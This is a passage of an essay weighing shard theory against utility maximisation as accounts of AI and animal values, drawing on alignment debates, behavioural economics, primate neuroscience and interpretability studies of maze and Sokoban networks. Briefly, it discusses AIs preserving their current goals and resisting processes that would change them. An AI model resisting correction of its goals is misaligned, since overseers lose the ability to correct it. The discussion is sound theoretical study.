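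The handshake, as Turner describes it, includes only the shards that are active when it takes place. A dormant shard can't bid, so the timing of the handshake matters a great deal. The AI's shard for winning games, for example, activates only once the AI is playing. An AI that settled its values in the middle of a game might permanently give winning much more weight than one that settled them when it wasn't playing. People have a similar problem when they resolve to eat less just after a large dinner, when they aren't hungry.

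### Would the original value survive?

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the AI would still care about diamonds after the handshake. He thinks the result depends very sensitively on how an agent resolves its internal conflicts. Most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but some could drop a nuclear bomb that killed as many. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might conclude that distant people matter as much as those in front of them, or that people in front of them matter as little as distant ones.

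One can't predict which desire will win on reflection from how strongly each is felt. Soares gives the example of someone who loves mocking people outside their own group but feels slightly uneasy about it. On reflection, the unease may win. Similarly, Turner's AI has many shards unrelated to diamonds, and others that are only roughly about them, such as a liking for glittering things. Soares expects that whatever best satisfies this mixture would not involve real diamonds at all.

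Turner answered that an AI that chooses plans mainly for the diamonds they lead to will choose a utility function for the same reason. It won't adopt a function if it can see that doing so would leave the universe without diamonds. He asked why the AI's other shards should replace the diamond-shard instead of sitting alongside it. A shard for making staples might compete with the diamond-shard for materials, but the two could divide them, using one kind of comet for staples and another for diamonds. He thinks the mockery is vulnerable because it directly conflicts with shards for kindness, which are more active when the person reflects. He still takes Soares's worry seriously, though he finds the problem comprehensible.

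His answer works if the diamond-shard is influential while the AI is reflecting. Soares can fairly say that nothing in the training guarantees this, because the AI was rewarded for reaching diamonds at the end of mazes, which is very different from reflecting on its values. One commenter suggested treating reflection as a context like any other and asking how far training in mazes strengthens the diamond-shard when the AI is thinking about itself. That seems right, and it would make part of the dispute testable by experiment. Another commenter guessed that the shards closest to planning, such as those for seeking power or doing science, would have an advantage. The commenter compared the other shards to an urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in sight, which a reflective person works around and doesn't regard as a moral principle.

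One question in the discussion was whether people have kept the values that evolution selected for. People with more education and income tend to have fewer children and spend more on other things, which suggests that clever agents can abandon an original aim. But many people with access to contraception and education still want children for their own sake. The commenter who pointed this out thought it was evidence against near-certain failure to keep the original values, but hardly evidence of success. Humans are only one case, and nobody was trying to preserve those values as they evolved, whereas an AI's trainers would be trying to preserve the AI's.

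Soares also pointed out that an AI that makes a decent number of diamonds is not the diamond maximiser his institute originally wanted to know how to build. Turner agrees and never claimed otherwise, but he thinks the institute chose the wrong problem.

### Reflective stability and Wei Dai's worries

Wei Dai also expects explicit maximisers because of reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if, after examining how it makes decisions, it would not choose to change that process. An agent whose dog-shard spoils its work isn't stable, because it can see an improvement by its own standards. An agent that maximises U usually is stable, because it would use U to assess a switch to some other function V, and an agent that pursues V will generally produce less of what U measures. Wei Dai says he knows of no other motivational structure that looks anywhere near stable, but he doesn't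 rule out that someone will discover one.

The argument has an exception, since other agents might reward a maximiser for changing its utility function, perhaps as part of a deal. It also doesn't show that every stable agent is a maximiser. The agent that cares for dogs at kennels and looks for diamonds at mines has no reason to change as long as the yields stay the same, even if it contains no utility function. But it might not remain stable if someone found diamonds under a kennel.

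Wei Dai asked why anyone should think shard agents are safe if Turner is right that they tend to become maximisers. He raised three worries.

The shards might choose a bad utility function, since individual shards needn't be very intelligent. Turner argues that they would reject any function whose consequences they could see were absurd, such as filling half the universe with tiny doglike shapes and the other half with tiny diamondlike ones, but this protects only against consequences they foresee. Suppose the agent measures dog care by how much the dogs wag their tails, which works well until it learns to build a machine that wags them. If the agent still has its dog-shard and uses the function only as a measure, it will see that the dogs are miserable and discard the function. But if the function has replaced the shard, nothing left in the agent would object. Turner's slogan, "Utility was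 made by the agent, for the agent", describes an agent that keeps its shards, whereas the handshake in his diamond story seems to produce one whose shards have been replaced.

Wei Dai also worried that the function might suit the AI but not us. Its shards are unlikely to match human ones exactly, in content or in relative strength. Turner hopes for a partial match. He guesses that each shard's share in the settlement will be roughly proportional to its strength, except that very weak shards will drop out. He would much prefer a guaranteed tenth of the reachable universe to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, so he would welcome an AI in which a modest shard cares about people.

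Whether a shard with a modest weight would get a modest share of resources depends on how the shards' utilities grow with the amount they get, which shard theory leaves open. Suppose a shard that cares about people has a weight of 0.1 in Harsanyi's sum, all the others together act as one shard with a weight of 0.9, and the two divide a stock of resources that are equally useful to both. If each shard's utility is proportional to the amount it gets, the sum is largest when the shard with the greater weight gets everything. If each shard's utility is the logarithm of the amount, so that every doubling is worth the same to it, the sum is largest when the shares equal the weights, and the shard that cares about people gets a tenth. Turner's guess therefore fits an agent whose wants have diminishing returns. Many human wants do, such as the desire for coffee, which people usually want only in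 limited amounts. But the trainers in his diamond story reward the AI for taking risky gambles on more diamonds, which pushes it away from diminishing returns.

Wentworth doubts that a partial match with human values would be worth much in any case. He cites Yudkowsky's argument that a future shaped by every human value except boredom would be a dystopia, perhaps because it would repeat one good experience for ever. Turner thinks human values are less fragile, because thousands of overlapping shards support them and losing one rarely matters.

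Wei Dai still worried that, even if shard agents would rather change slowly, competition might force them to become more like optimisers before they are ready, or to build a riskier kind of AI that competes better. He compared this to people's difficulty in stopping their own AI arms race. Turner's account of how shards reach agreement can't resolve this worry, because the pressure comes from outside the agent.

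### Agents that stay plural

Others think that neither people nor AI systems will make the change. The pseudonymous writer DragonGod argued in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) that a fixed goal may be "anti-natural" for intelligent systems. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions are well described as maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. On this view, people and other animals aren't strongly coherent. Like Turner, DragonGod points to evolution, which produced animals that value play and friendship for themselves, rather than as means to the single goal of passing on their genes. Pressure to avoid waste affects how those values shape decisions, but it doesn't replace them with a single ranking.

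DragonGod labels all this low-confidence speculation, and asks anyone who doubts it whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of one simple utility function. Most people would surely refuse, but mainly because the function is simple, which makes the question less decisive than it seems. Many people would take a pill that stopped them from daydreaming at work or paying twice for the same thing, if it left everything they cared about in place.

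One reply to the post distinguishes several claims that could all be true. Capable AI agents will pursue goals, and they will do so through shards. Over time, an agent's shards will learn not to interfere with one another, and the agent will resolve the inconsistencies it notices in what it currently cares about most. It still won't want to become a maximiser in every context, because that would mean changing itself in ways that conflict with its current values. This description plausibly fits most thoughtful adults.

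Another reader objected that such an agent could build a separate maximiser instead of changing itself. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design one. Sophisticated intelligence has so far come only from processes that search for whatever works, such as evolution and training, and DragonGod doesn't expect these to produce maximisers. The reader replied that one can always put a mind inside a loop that generates plans, scores them and carries out the best. The reader said this would be inefficient and usually a very bad idea, but would get more efficient if enough people worked on it. The reader seems to be right, because DragonGod's argument is about what training tends to produce and doesn't rule out someone building a maximiser on purpose. Wei Dai says he is already partly a goal-directed optimiser and would like to hand that part of his thinking over to a superintelligence one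 day.

Ngo offers another reason why an AI might keep many goals. He had argued that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematised until they converge on something very simple. In *Coalitional agency*, he suggests that people, or the AIs themselves, may try to prevent this. Almost any agent benefits from keeping its present goals, so an AI with many goals has a reason to resist any process that would reduce them to one.

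In 2025, after leaving OpenAI, he sketched what such an agent might be like. He objects that Harsanyi's theorem leaves too few ways to combine goals. Suppose Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to the amount of cake they get, and they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care how it divides the cake, and the smallest bribe could make it give everything to either of them. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes.

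Some of this disappears if each extra slice is worth less than the last, since a weighted sum then favours sharing. The difficulty about the coin remains for anything they can't divide. Ngo also points out that a merged agent has to find out how much each party wants things, and that the parties have a reason to exaggerate. This is less obviously a problem for shards than for people, because shards mostly can't plan a lie. But if the planner follows whichever shard bids highest, learning will strengthen high bids whether or not they reflect strong preferences, which could have much the same effect as exaggeration.

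Ngo therefore thinks the parties should agree on a method for making decisions that each of them does best by following honestly, as when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. Like Pope, he thinks it hopeless to bargain over every situation that might arise, but a method can handle situations that nobody foresaw. The parties might vote, take turns at random, or give each party sole charge of one type of decision, which is how the agent at the kennel and the mine gets its 40 of each. In the fuller version, an agent's parts would settle what to believe through something like a prediction market, in which they bet on what will happen. They would bid at auction for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on what to value. Such an agent is a coalition whose members are also coalitions, down to very simple parts.

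A critic replied that coalitions of this kind are unstable, because their members could always pick a leader at random and let it decide everything, which would leave an ordinary expected utility maximiser in charge. Ngo thinks they would lose too much by doing so, and the example of the dogs and diamonds supports this. A leader who cared only about dogs would provide 50 units of dog care and find no diamonds, and a leader who cared only about diamonds would do the opposite. Before the draw, each side could expect an average of 25, compared with the 40 it gets when each side controls one place. In the cake example, though, Alice and Bob would lose nothing on average by picking a leader at random, because neither can make better use of a slice than the other. A coalition is worth keeping when its members are good at different things or when they would rather not gamble. Ngo accepts that the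 idea needs much more mathematics before it amounts to a theory of agency.

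## Which account fits the choices of people and animals better?

Both accounts have to fit the choices that people and animals make now. Pope and Turner offer several quirks of human choice as evidence for shards. Each conflicts with the simplest kind of utility model, but economists have built richer models to deal with most of them.

### The sweets aisle

A shopper who wants to eat less sugar takes a longer route through the supermarket to avoid the sweets. Pope and Turner find this very strange for someone who maximises expected utility over things like sweets, health and spare time. Such a person would decide whether to buy sweets and wouldn't care which aisle she walked down. In a simple utility model, an extra option can't make anyone worse off, because they can always ignore it. On the shard account, she takes the longer route because seeing the sweets would activate her sweet-shard.

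The economist's reply about the Oreos was that resisting temptation is unpleasant. In 2001 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a precise version of that reply. Their theory ranks menus, meaning the sets of options from which a person will later choose. Each option x has two numbers: u(x) is how good it is in the person's considered judgement, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The value of a menu is

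U(menu) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x)

where each maximum is over the options on the menu. The person picks the option with the highest total of u and v. If that isn't the most tempting option, she also pays a cost of self-control, equal to the difference in v between the two.

Suppose going home without sweets has u = 5 and v = 0, and buying them has u = 2 and v = 2. In the sweets aisle, u + v is 5 without sweets and 4 with them, so she doesn't buy them, but resisting them reduces her utility by 2 and the aisle is worth only 3. A route without sweets is worth 5, so she will accept any detour that reduces her utility by less than 2, even though she knows she would have resisted. If the sweets were twice as tempting, with v = 4, she would buy them. The aisle would then be worth 2, and she would accept a detour that reduced her utility by up to 3.

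So a single fixed function can explain the detour. Gul and Pesendorfer derive this function from axioms close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which they apply to menus instead of final outcomes.

In their formula, though, temptation depends on what is available, whereas on the shard account it depends on what the shopper sees or thinks about. Walter Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen had separated these two factors in a 1970 experiment. They promised young children a favourite treat if they waited, and a less attractive one if they called the experimenter back early. Both groups had the same options, but children who could see both treats waited about 1 minute on average, while children who could see neither waited about 11. An economist can let v depend on what is in view, but then the strength of a desire depends on context, as shard theorists say it does.

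### $500 today or $505 tomorrow

Pope and Turner next consider two choices about money. People tend to take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but when the choice is between $500 in 365 days and $505 in 366 days, they tend to wait for the extra $5.

The standard utility model multiplies the value of a payment by the same factor, δ, for each day of delay. Someone who takes $500 today over $505 tomorrow must have a δ below about 0.990, since otherwise 505 × δ would exceed 500. She would also take the smaller payment if both were delayed by a year, because the extra 365 days reduce both values in the same proportion. With that δ, $500 in a year would be worth no more than about $13 to her now, which is implausible for anyone who saves money.

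According to shard theory, money available now activates shards that quick gains have reinforced, but a choice between two payments due next year does not. Pope and Turner suggest that people may not calculate a discount, and that discounting is only an observer's description of the combined effect of their shards.

Economists usually add a second factor, β, that applies to everything in the future. If β is 0.98 and daily discounting is negligible, $505 tomorrow counts as $494.90, so the person takes the $500 today. Next year's payments count as $490 and $494.90, so she chooses the larger one. This fits her choices, but her ranking is no longer fixed, because when day 365 arrives she will want to reverse the choice she made a year earlier. Gul and Pesendorfer can avoid this by treating immediate money as a temptation, which leaves her ranking of menus unchanged.

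An ordinary maximiser might also choose this way if she didn't quite trust the experimenter. A 1 per cent chance that any delayed payment will fail to arrive reduces the expected value of tomorrow's $505 to $499.95, but it reduces both of next year's payments by the same proportion. In a 2012 study, James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger tried to make later payments as reliable and convenient as immediate ones, and found no clear evidence of a special preference for immediate money. Three years later, Sprenger, Ned Augenblick and Muriel Niederle found a much clearer preference for putting off tedious work than for getting money early. Money is therefore a poor example for Pope and Turner. Effort is a better one, though a model with β also fits it.

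### Framing and sunk costs

Framing effects are harder for a utility theorist to explain. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another group could let 400 people die for certain or take a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, and 78 per cent chose the gamble. The two groups faced the same options in different words, so no utility function over the number of survivors can explain both majorities. A utility function could explain them if the wording counted as part of the outcome, but that would break Broome's rule that outcomes differ only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other.

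A shard theorist can say that "saved" and "die" activate different shards, but this doesn't predict which wording will make people cautious. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory does predict this. In their model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. If, for illustration, the value of a number of lives is its square root, saving 200 is worth 14.1 and the gamble only 8.2, so people should prefer the certain option. Counted as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and the gamble −16.3, so people should prefer to gamble. Prospect theory therefore predicts the result better than either shard theory or expected utility maximisation, but like shard theory it makes preferences depend on the wording of the choice.

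People also persist with projects because they have already spent money or effort that they can't get back. Pope and Turner suggest that the shards active during a project are mostly those that bid for it, and that a project in front of someone activates shards more strongly than an imagined alternative does. They admit that evidence from pigeons goes against this explanation.

Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino published experiments in 2005 in which pigeons pecked for food without knowing how many pecks a trial would take. The birds could abandon a trial and start another. Suppose that half of the trials take 10 pecks and half take 80. After 10 pecks without food, a pigeon needs 70 more if it persists, but an average of 20 if it starts again and gives up on every trial after 10 pecks. The pigeons in the experiments were most likely to persist wrongly when nothing signalled that a trial had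 become a long one, which suggests that they often hadn't noticed.

Navarro and Fantino then gave some pigeons a history of reinforcement that they expected to encourage persistence, but those pigeons persisted less than the others. If rewards had built up a shard for carrying on, these pigeons should have persisted more. Their extra experience may have taught them to recognise a bad trial, but this explanation relies on a change in belief.

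### Monkeys and juice

Neuroscientists have spent about twenty years giving monkeys choices between juices. They train each monkey until it knows what it will get for choosing each symbol on a screen, which removes most of the doubt about beliefs that made the baby's behaviour ambiguous.

In a 2006 experiment, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of the first juice or three of the second, a drop of the first is worth three times as much to it. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes the three types of neuron they found. Some tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some the value of the juice the monkey chose, and some which juice it chose. Their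 activity didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) reports that the value signal for one juice also stayed the same when the alternative changed, so choices based on such a signal have to be transitive.

These signals appear to influence choices. A study that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite found that people with damage to this region violated transitivity more often than healthy people when choosing between foods. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) temporarily switched off a similar region in mice, which made the relative value of two juices change erratically. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation in monkeys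 disrupted the comparison of values without changing the values themselves.

Part of the brain does something close to what an explicit maximiser would do, at least in choices between two drinks shown on a screen. This is more than the as-if claim requires, and it is evidence against the view that brains contain nothing like a utility.

The monkeys' choices also pass demanding tests. In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) had two monkeys choose between pairs of liquids, such as blackcurrant juice with grape juice. They kept one pair fixed, added 0.1 ml of one liquid to the other pair, and adjusted that pair's second liquid until the monkey chose both pairs equally often. They found 921 such points over several months. The curves through points of equal value never crossed, and one monkey would give up about twice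 as much blackcurrant juice as it gained in grape juice. The monkeys' preferences were transitive and stayed consistent when the number of options changed.

A monkey with one of Thornley's preferential gaps between two pairs would go on choosing at random when the experimenter improved one pair slightly. But the points of equal choice in these data were precise, typically to within about 0.05 ml, so any gaps must have been narrow.

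In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021) tested four monkeys, each trained on more than 10,000 trials. The researchers picked three amounts of juice and offered each monkey a choice between the middle amount and a gamble on the other two. They raised the chance of winning the largest amount in steps of 10 percentage points. All four monkeys preferred the middle amount when that chance was low and the gamble when it was high, and were indifferent at some point in between, as the continuity axiom requires. In all 141 sets of three amounts, monkeys that usually chose A over B and B over C also usually chose A over C, as transitivity requires. In 125 of the sets, they chose A over C at least as reliably as they chose A over B or B over C.

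The monkeys' choices follow the independence axiom, which people violate in Allais's puzzle, less closely. *Risky choice*, a 2022 study of three monkeys, found few outright reversals of preference but substantial shifts in how often the monkeys chose each gamble. A model that distorts probabilities, as prospect theory does, fitted their choices better than expected utility. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) found that the two species made comparable choices. The monkeys therefore behave as if they have a stable scale of value but do not apply it to gambles in the way expected utility theory predicts.

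A monkey's choices can vary even when nothing has changed, so some experiments count an option as preferred if the monkey picks it more than half the time. Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021) analysed earlier data on capuchin monkeys and rejected the hypothesis that the animals always maximise one utility function, but couldn't reject a model in which the function varies at random. A model in which it varied with the situation instead would be close to shard theory.

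### Does the value signal depend on context?

A neuron that tracks the value of a juice adjusts its firing to the range of amounts on offer. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that this adjustment takes at least 10 to 20 trials to complete. If a neuron fires 20 times a second for the largest amount available, two drops will produce 20 spikes a second when the maximum is two drops, but only 4 when the maximum is ten.

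*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of amounts on offer leaves the monkeys' preferences as they were. If the monkeys simply compared these firing rates, a juice would lose much of its appeal whenever larger amounts of it became available, so some later step must correct for the adjustment. Anyone looking for shards inside a brain or a network could therefore mistake such an adjustment for a value that changes with context, because a component can depend on context even when the choices it contributes to do not.

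The animal's state does change its choices. Yamada, Tymula and colleagues found that monkeys avoid risk more when they are thirsty (*Thirst-dependent risk preferences in monkeys identify a primitive form of wealth*, 2013). An economist can explain this by including thirst in the outcome, as with the rats that ran to the salty water.

The larger limitation of the monkey experiments is that the conditions stay almost the same throughout. Each animal sits in the same kind of chair and chooses between the same symbols for months, and Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues began collecting data only once its preferences seemed stable. The results show that monkeys come close to maximising expected utility within one narrow domain, which shard theorists already accept. To test whether a single utility function holds across settings, which shard theorists deny, an experimenter would have to reward a monkey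 for choosing grape juice in one room and blackcurrant in another, then offer both in a third. A fixed utility function predicts the same rate of exchange between the juices in all three rooms, provided the monkey is equally thirsty and knows what it will get.

### Habits and goals

A rat that presses a lever for sugar may want the sugar, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the movement. Psychologists distinguish these possibilities with a test called outcome devaluation. The rat first learns to press the lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it a drug that causes nausea after it eats the food. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it produces nothing, so the rat cannot learn from the taste that pressing is no longer worthwhile. The rat will therefore press less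 only if it connects the lever with a food it no longer wants.

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed less after he devalued the food. Rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats whose food he hadn't devalued, because with enough practice pressing had become a habit.

No sensible utility function over food explains why a rat would work for something it doesn't want. Shard theory can explain it easily, because past rewards have strengthened the rat's tendency to press the lever when it is present. But Adams's rats seemed to care about the outcome first and acquire the reflex with practice, which is hard to square with shard theory's story of the baby, in which reflexes come first and concern for the juice itself comes later. Pope and Turner could answer that an adult rat already has a good world model, which a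 newborn lacks.

Another result fits shard theory better. Bernard Balleine showed in 1992 that rats trained to press for food while well fed did not press more when they became hungry, unless they had eaten that food while hungry before. The rats apparently had to learn the food's value as a goal when hungry, as one would expect if values come from experience in particular contexts. By contrast, the rats in the salt experiment sought out salt the first time they needed it, so animals may have more than one way of giving value to things.

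In people, habits have proved harder to produce in the laboratory. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that volunteers who had practised for three days kept pressing a button to earn a snack even after eating their fill of it, while those who had practised for one day cut back. But in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to make people's behaviour more habitual by training them for longer. In some such experiments, researchers tell participants that an outcome has become worthless, and most change their behaviour at once.

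The devaluation test also connects to the value neurons. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 review, reports that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond less to the smell of a juice after the animal has drunk its fill. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that damage to the central part of this region makes monkeys much less likely to switch away from a food they are tired of, although they still have ordinary food preferences and become full. Without the region, an animal seems to lose the ability to choose according to its current wants. Ordinary behaviour therefore seems to combine habits, which fit shard theory, with a system that evaluates outcomes, which both accounts can accommodate.

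### Heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that shard theory understates the role of genes. Many human values are partly heritable, and the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. Miller argues that shard theory implies the opposite, because if genes only set up reward circuits before birth, their influence should shrink as experience accumulates. He also cites brain-imaging evidence that genes influence the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex, which Pope and Turner assume starts out close to random.

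Byrnes isn't surprised that heritability rises with age, because people need time to find the ways of living that suit their innate rewards. A child whose genes would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her won't hold them if she has never heard them. By adulthood she probably will have heard them and found them appealing. Byrnes also thinks genes can lay out the cortex's large-scale wiring and leave the details to learning, much as engineers fix the layout of a neural network before training it. Pope says that shard theory doesn't predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

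Pope and Turner argue that genes can't directly make people afraid of death, because the concept of death is learned and genes can't locate it in a particular brain. Miller replies that by this reasoning genes couldn't build a spine either. Pope answers that his point applies only to circuits that must connect with learned concepts. That distinction is fair, but the rats' built-in predictor for salt suggests that evolution can work around this problem.

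Miller's objection concerns how people acquire their values much more than whether those values form a single utility function. A person could inherit a steady preference for security over adventure, or a tendency to lose her temper only in traffic. Either would make twins more alike, but only the second depends on context.

### Top-down influences

The 2024 review *shard theory is it true for humans* objects that shard theory leaves out top-down attention, in which people direct their attention according to a goal, as when they make themselves listen to a lecture. In bottom-up attention, by contrast, something stands out because it is bright or loud, or because it came with a reward in the past. In one experiment it describes, people had to find circles of a certain colour, and circles whose colour had previously earned them money drew their attention. The review argues that people take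 most of the concepts behind their long-term plans from what others tell or show them, and that conscious thought can connect experiences from very different situations.

If that is right, people are more coherent than a collection of separately reinforced influences would be. Two examples are Filan's veganism and the adjustments people make when an experimenter tells them an outcome is worthless.

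Pope can again reply that shards respond to thoughts as well as surroundings. But a shard activated by a belief that the person holds in every situation is hard to distinguish from a term in a utility function. The review itself doesn't claim that conscious plans always determine what people do, and notes that nobody would need to diet if they did.

An experiment with monkeys suggests why people often give in to temptation. Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, trained two monkeys to watch one of two pictures for a change in brightness. Each picture had long been associated with a certain amount of juice. The monkeys' behaviour showed that they attended to the correct picture, but neurons in their orbitofrontal cortex mostly tracked the value of whichever picture had come with more juice. Directing attention to the other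 picture did little to reduce that signal. People can presumably control their thoughts better than monkeys can, but a dieter who keeps her eyes on her salad may still register the value of the cake beside it.

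## What do researchers find when they look inside trained networks?

Researchers can try something close to removing a single desire from a neural network and seeing what changes, which is hard to do with a monkey or a shopper.

### What each account predicts

If the shard account is right about a network, researchers should find several sets of computations that each influence its output strongly on some inputs and weakly on others, and they should be able to remove any one set without much effect on the rest. An explicit maximiser should contain a part that scores outcomes by the same standard on every input, and a search that picks whatever scores highest.

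On AXRP, Pope described an intermediate possibility, in which learned preferences could act on a plan while it is still taking shape and keep improving it. Such a network might never have a set of finished plans to score, and it wouldn't divide neatly into a planner and an evaluator.

Many findings would fit both accounts. Any agent that heads for cheese has to represent where the cheese is, whether it has a cheese-shard or a utility function, and either kind of agent can look ahead. A component that responds to context proves little by itself, since the neurons in the monkeys adjusted to the range of juice on offer while the monkeys' preferences stayed the same. The best evidence for shards would again be a preference that changes with context while the outcomes and the network's information stay the same.

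### The maze and the cheese

Turner cites a study he supervised as evidence that real networks develop several situational shards. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a policy network with 3.5 million adjustable numbers. The network takes a picture of a maze as input and either moves in one of four directions or stays put.

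A team led by Lauro Langosco had trained this network and 14 others like it, each on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. Reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the attempt. For the network that Turner's group mainly studied, the cheese always lay somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. So during training, heading for the top right usually earned the same reward as heading for the cheese.

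The group then tested the network with cheese anywhere in the maze. They looked at 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the corner block and the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner at what they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. In others it went towards the top right instead, and sometimes it reached neither.

The network was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. Together, these three distances predicted the result correctly 82.4 per cent of the time.

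The straight-line distance matters most for shard theory. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to the cheese, and an agent that wanted to reach it quickly would consider only the number of steps. If cheese just behind a wall attracts the network more than cheese the same number of steps away but farther off in the picture, seeing it nearby seems to have its own effect, as with the dieter's Oreos. Mini and colleagues conclude that nearness in the picture activates the goal.

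But the evidence for this effect is weak. Predictions that leave out the straight-line distance are still right 81.7 per cent of the time. The group repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, including the main one. A longer straight-line distance made cheese-seeking less likely in nine of them, had no effect in three, and had the opposite effect in one. The number of steps and the distance from the corner had the expected effect in all 13.

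The distance between the cheese and the corner is the best predictor, but it is also the easiest for an expected utility theorist to explain. The network had never been rewarded for reaching cheese far from the corner, so it may expect little reward from such cheese. As with the baby in the garden, a weaker desire and a lower expectation would produce the same behaviour.

### Editing the cheese

To get past this problem, the group examined the network's internal state. About halfway through the network, this state consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the maze. The group looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was.

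They checked this by replacing the numbers in those channels with numbers from another maze. The network's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, information about the position of the cheese. The result was less clear when they measured the average change in action probabilities over all the squares of 30 mazes, which was 1.26 per cent for cheese in a random place and 0.88 per cent for cheese in the same place.

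Next they raised just one of the 32,768 numbers, in channel 55. The network often set off for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the average probability per step of taking the direct route there. In 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At those averages, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong turn about 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of the time. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. It was also harder to steer the network to squares far from the path to the top right.

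The most direct test of separate influences used two "steering vectors". The group subtracted the network's state with the cheese absent from its state with the cheese present, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector as the network ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the network more likely to go there. Applying both edits at once produced both effects, as one would expect if the two influences were separate. However, adding the cheese vector didn't make the network more likely to head for the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it less likely to go to the corner.

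Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that the edit changes whether or where the network registers cheese, not how much weight it gives to cheese. An explicit maximiser would also ignore cheese it couldn't see and walk to a place where it wrongly registered some. The edits show that a representation of cheese guides the network's movements, but both accounts require such a representation.

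The study therefore supports the shard account mainly through the network's behaviour, which one fixed desire for cheese cannot explain. Mini and colleagues suggest that policy networks in general may be well understood as pursuing several context-dependent goals, which is a large generalisation from one family of maze-solvers. This network chooses each move from the current picture alone, so it can't keep to a plan it made earlier. Both of its goals are by-products of one reward, and training never made it choose between them. The study therefore cannot show what happens when an agent has to trade off two things that have each brought reward, or when it can think about its own preferences. Answering Filan's question about designing a laptop requires evidence from networks that plan.

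### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays Sokoban very well, although it has no built-in model of the game or planning routine. It has a memory, and it runs several rounds of computation before each move.

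Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read such a network's memory. For each square, one probe predicts whether the agent will later push a box off it, and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. In some levels, the network first represents an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the extra computation improved its plans.

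They then edited the plans. In levels with a short and a long route, they wrote "never" into the memory for squares on the short route, and the correct direction for the start of the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way round in 98.8 per cent of cases, and push a box the long way round in 80.6 per cent. Similar edits using random vectors worked in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases respectively. The stored plan therefore influences what the agent does.

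These plans can be long. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found one that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also walked in circles at the start of some levels. Training had encouraged this behaviour, which gave the network more time to compute.

It is less obvious what scores the plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the process through the network's weights. Some channels hold a number for each square and direction, and a high number means a box on that square will go that way. Small sets of weights copy a high number onto the next square along, which extends the route. A wall produces a negative number that spreads back along the route and erases it. When two routes compete, the direction with the higher number suppresses the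 other.

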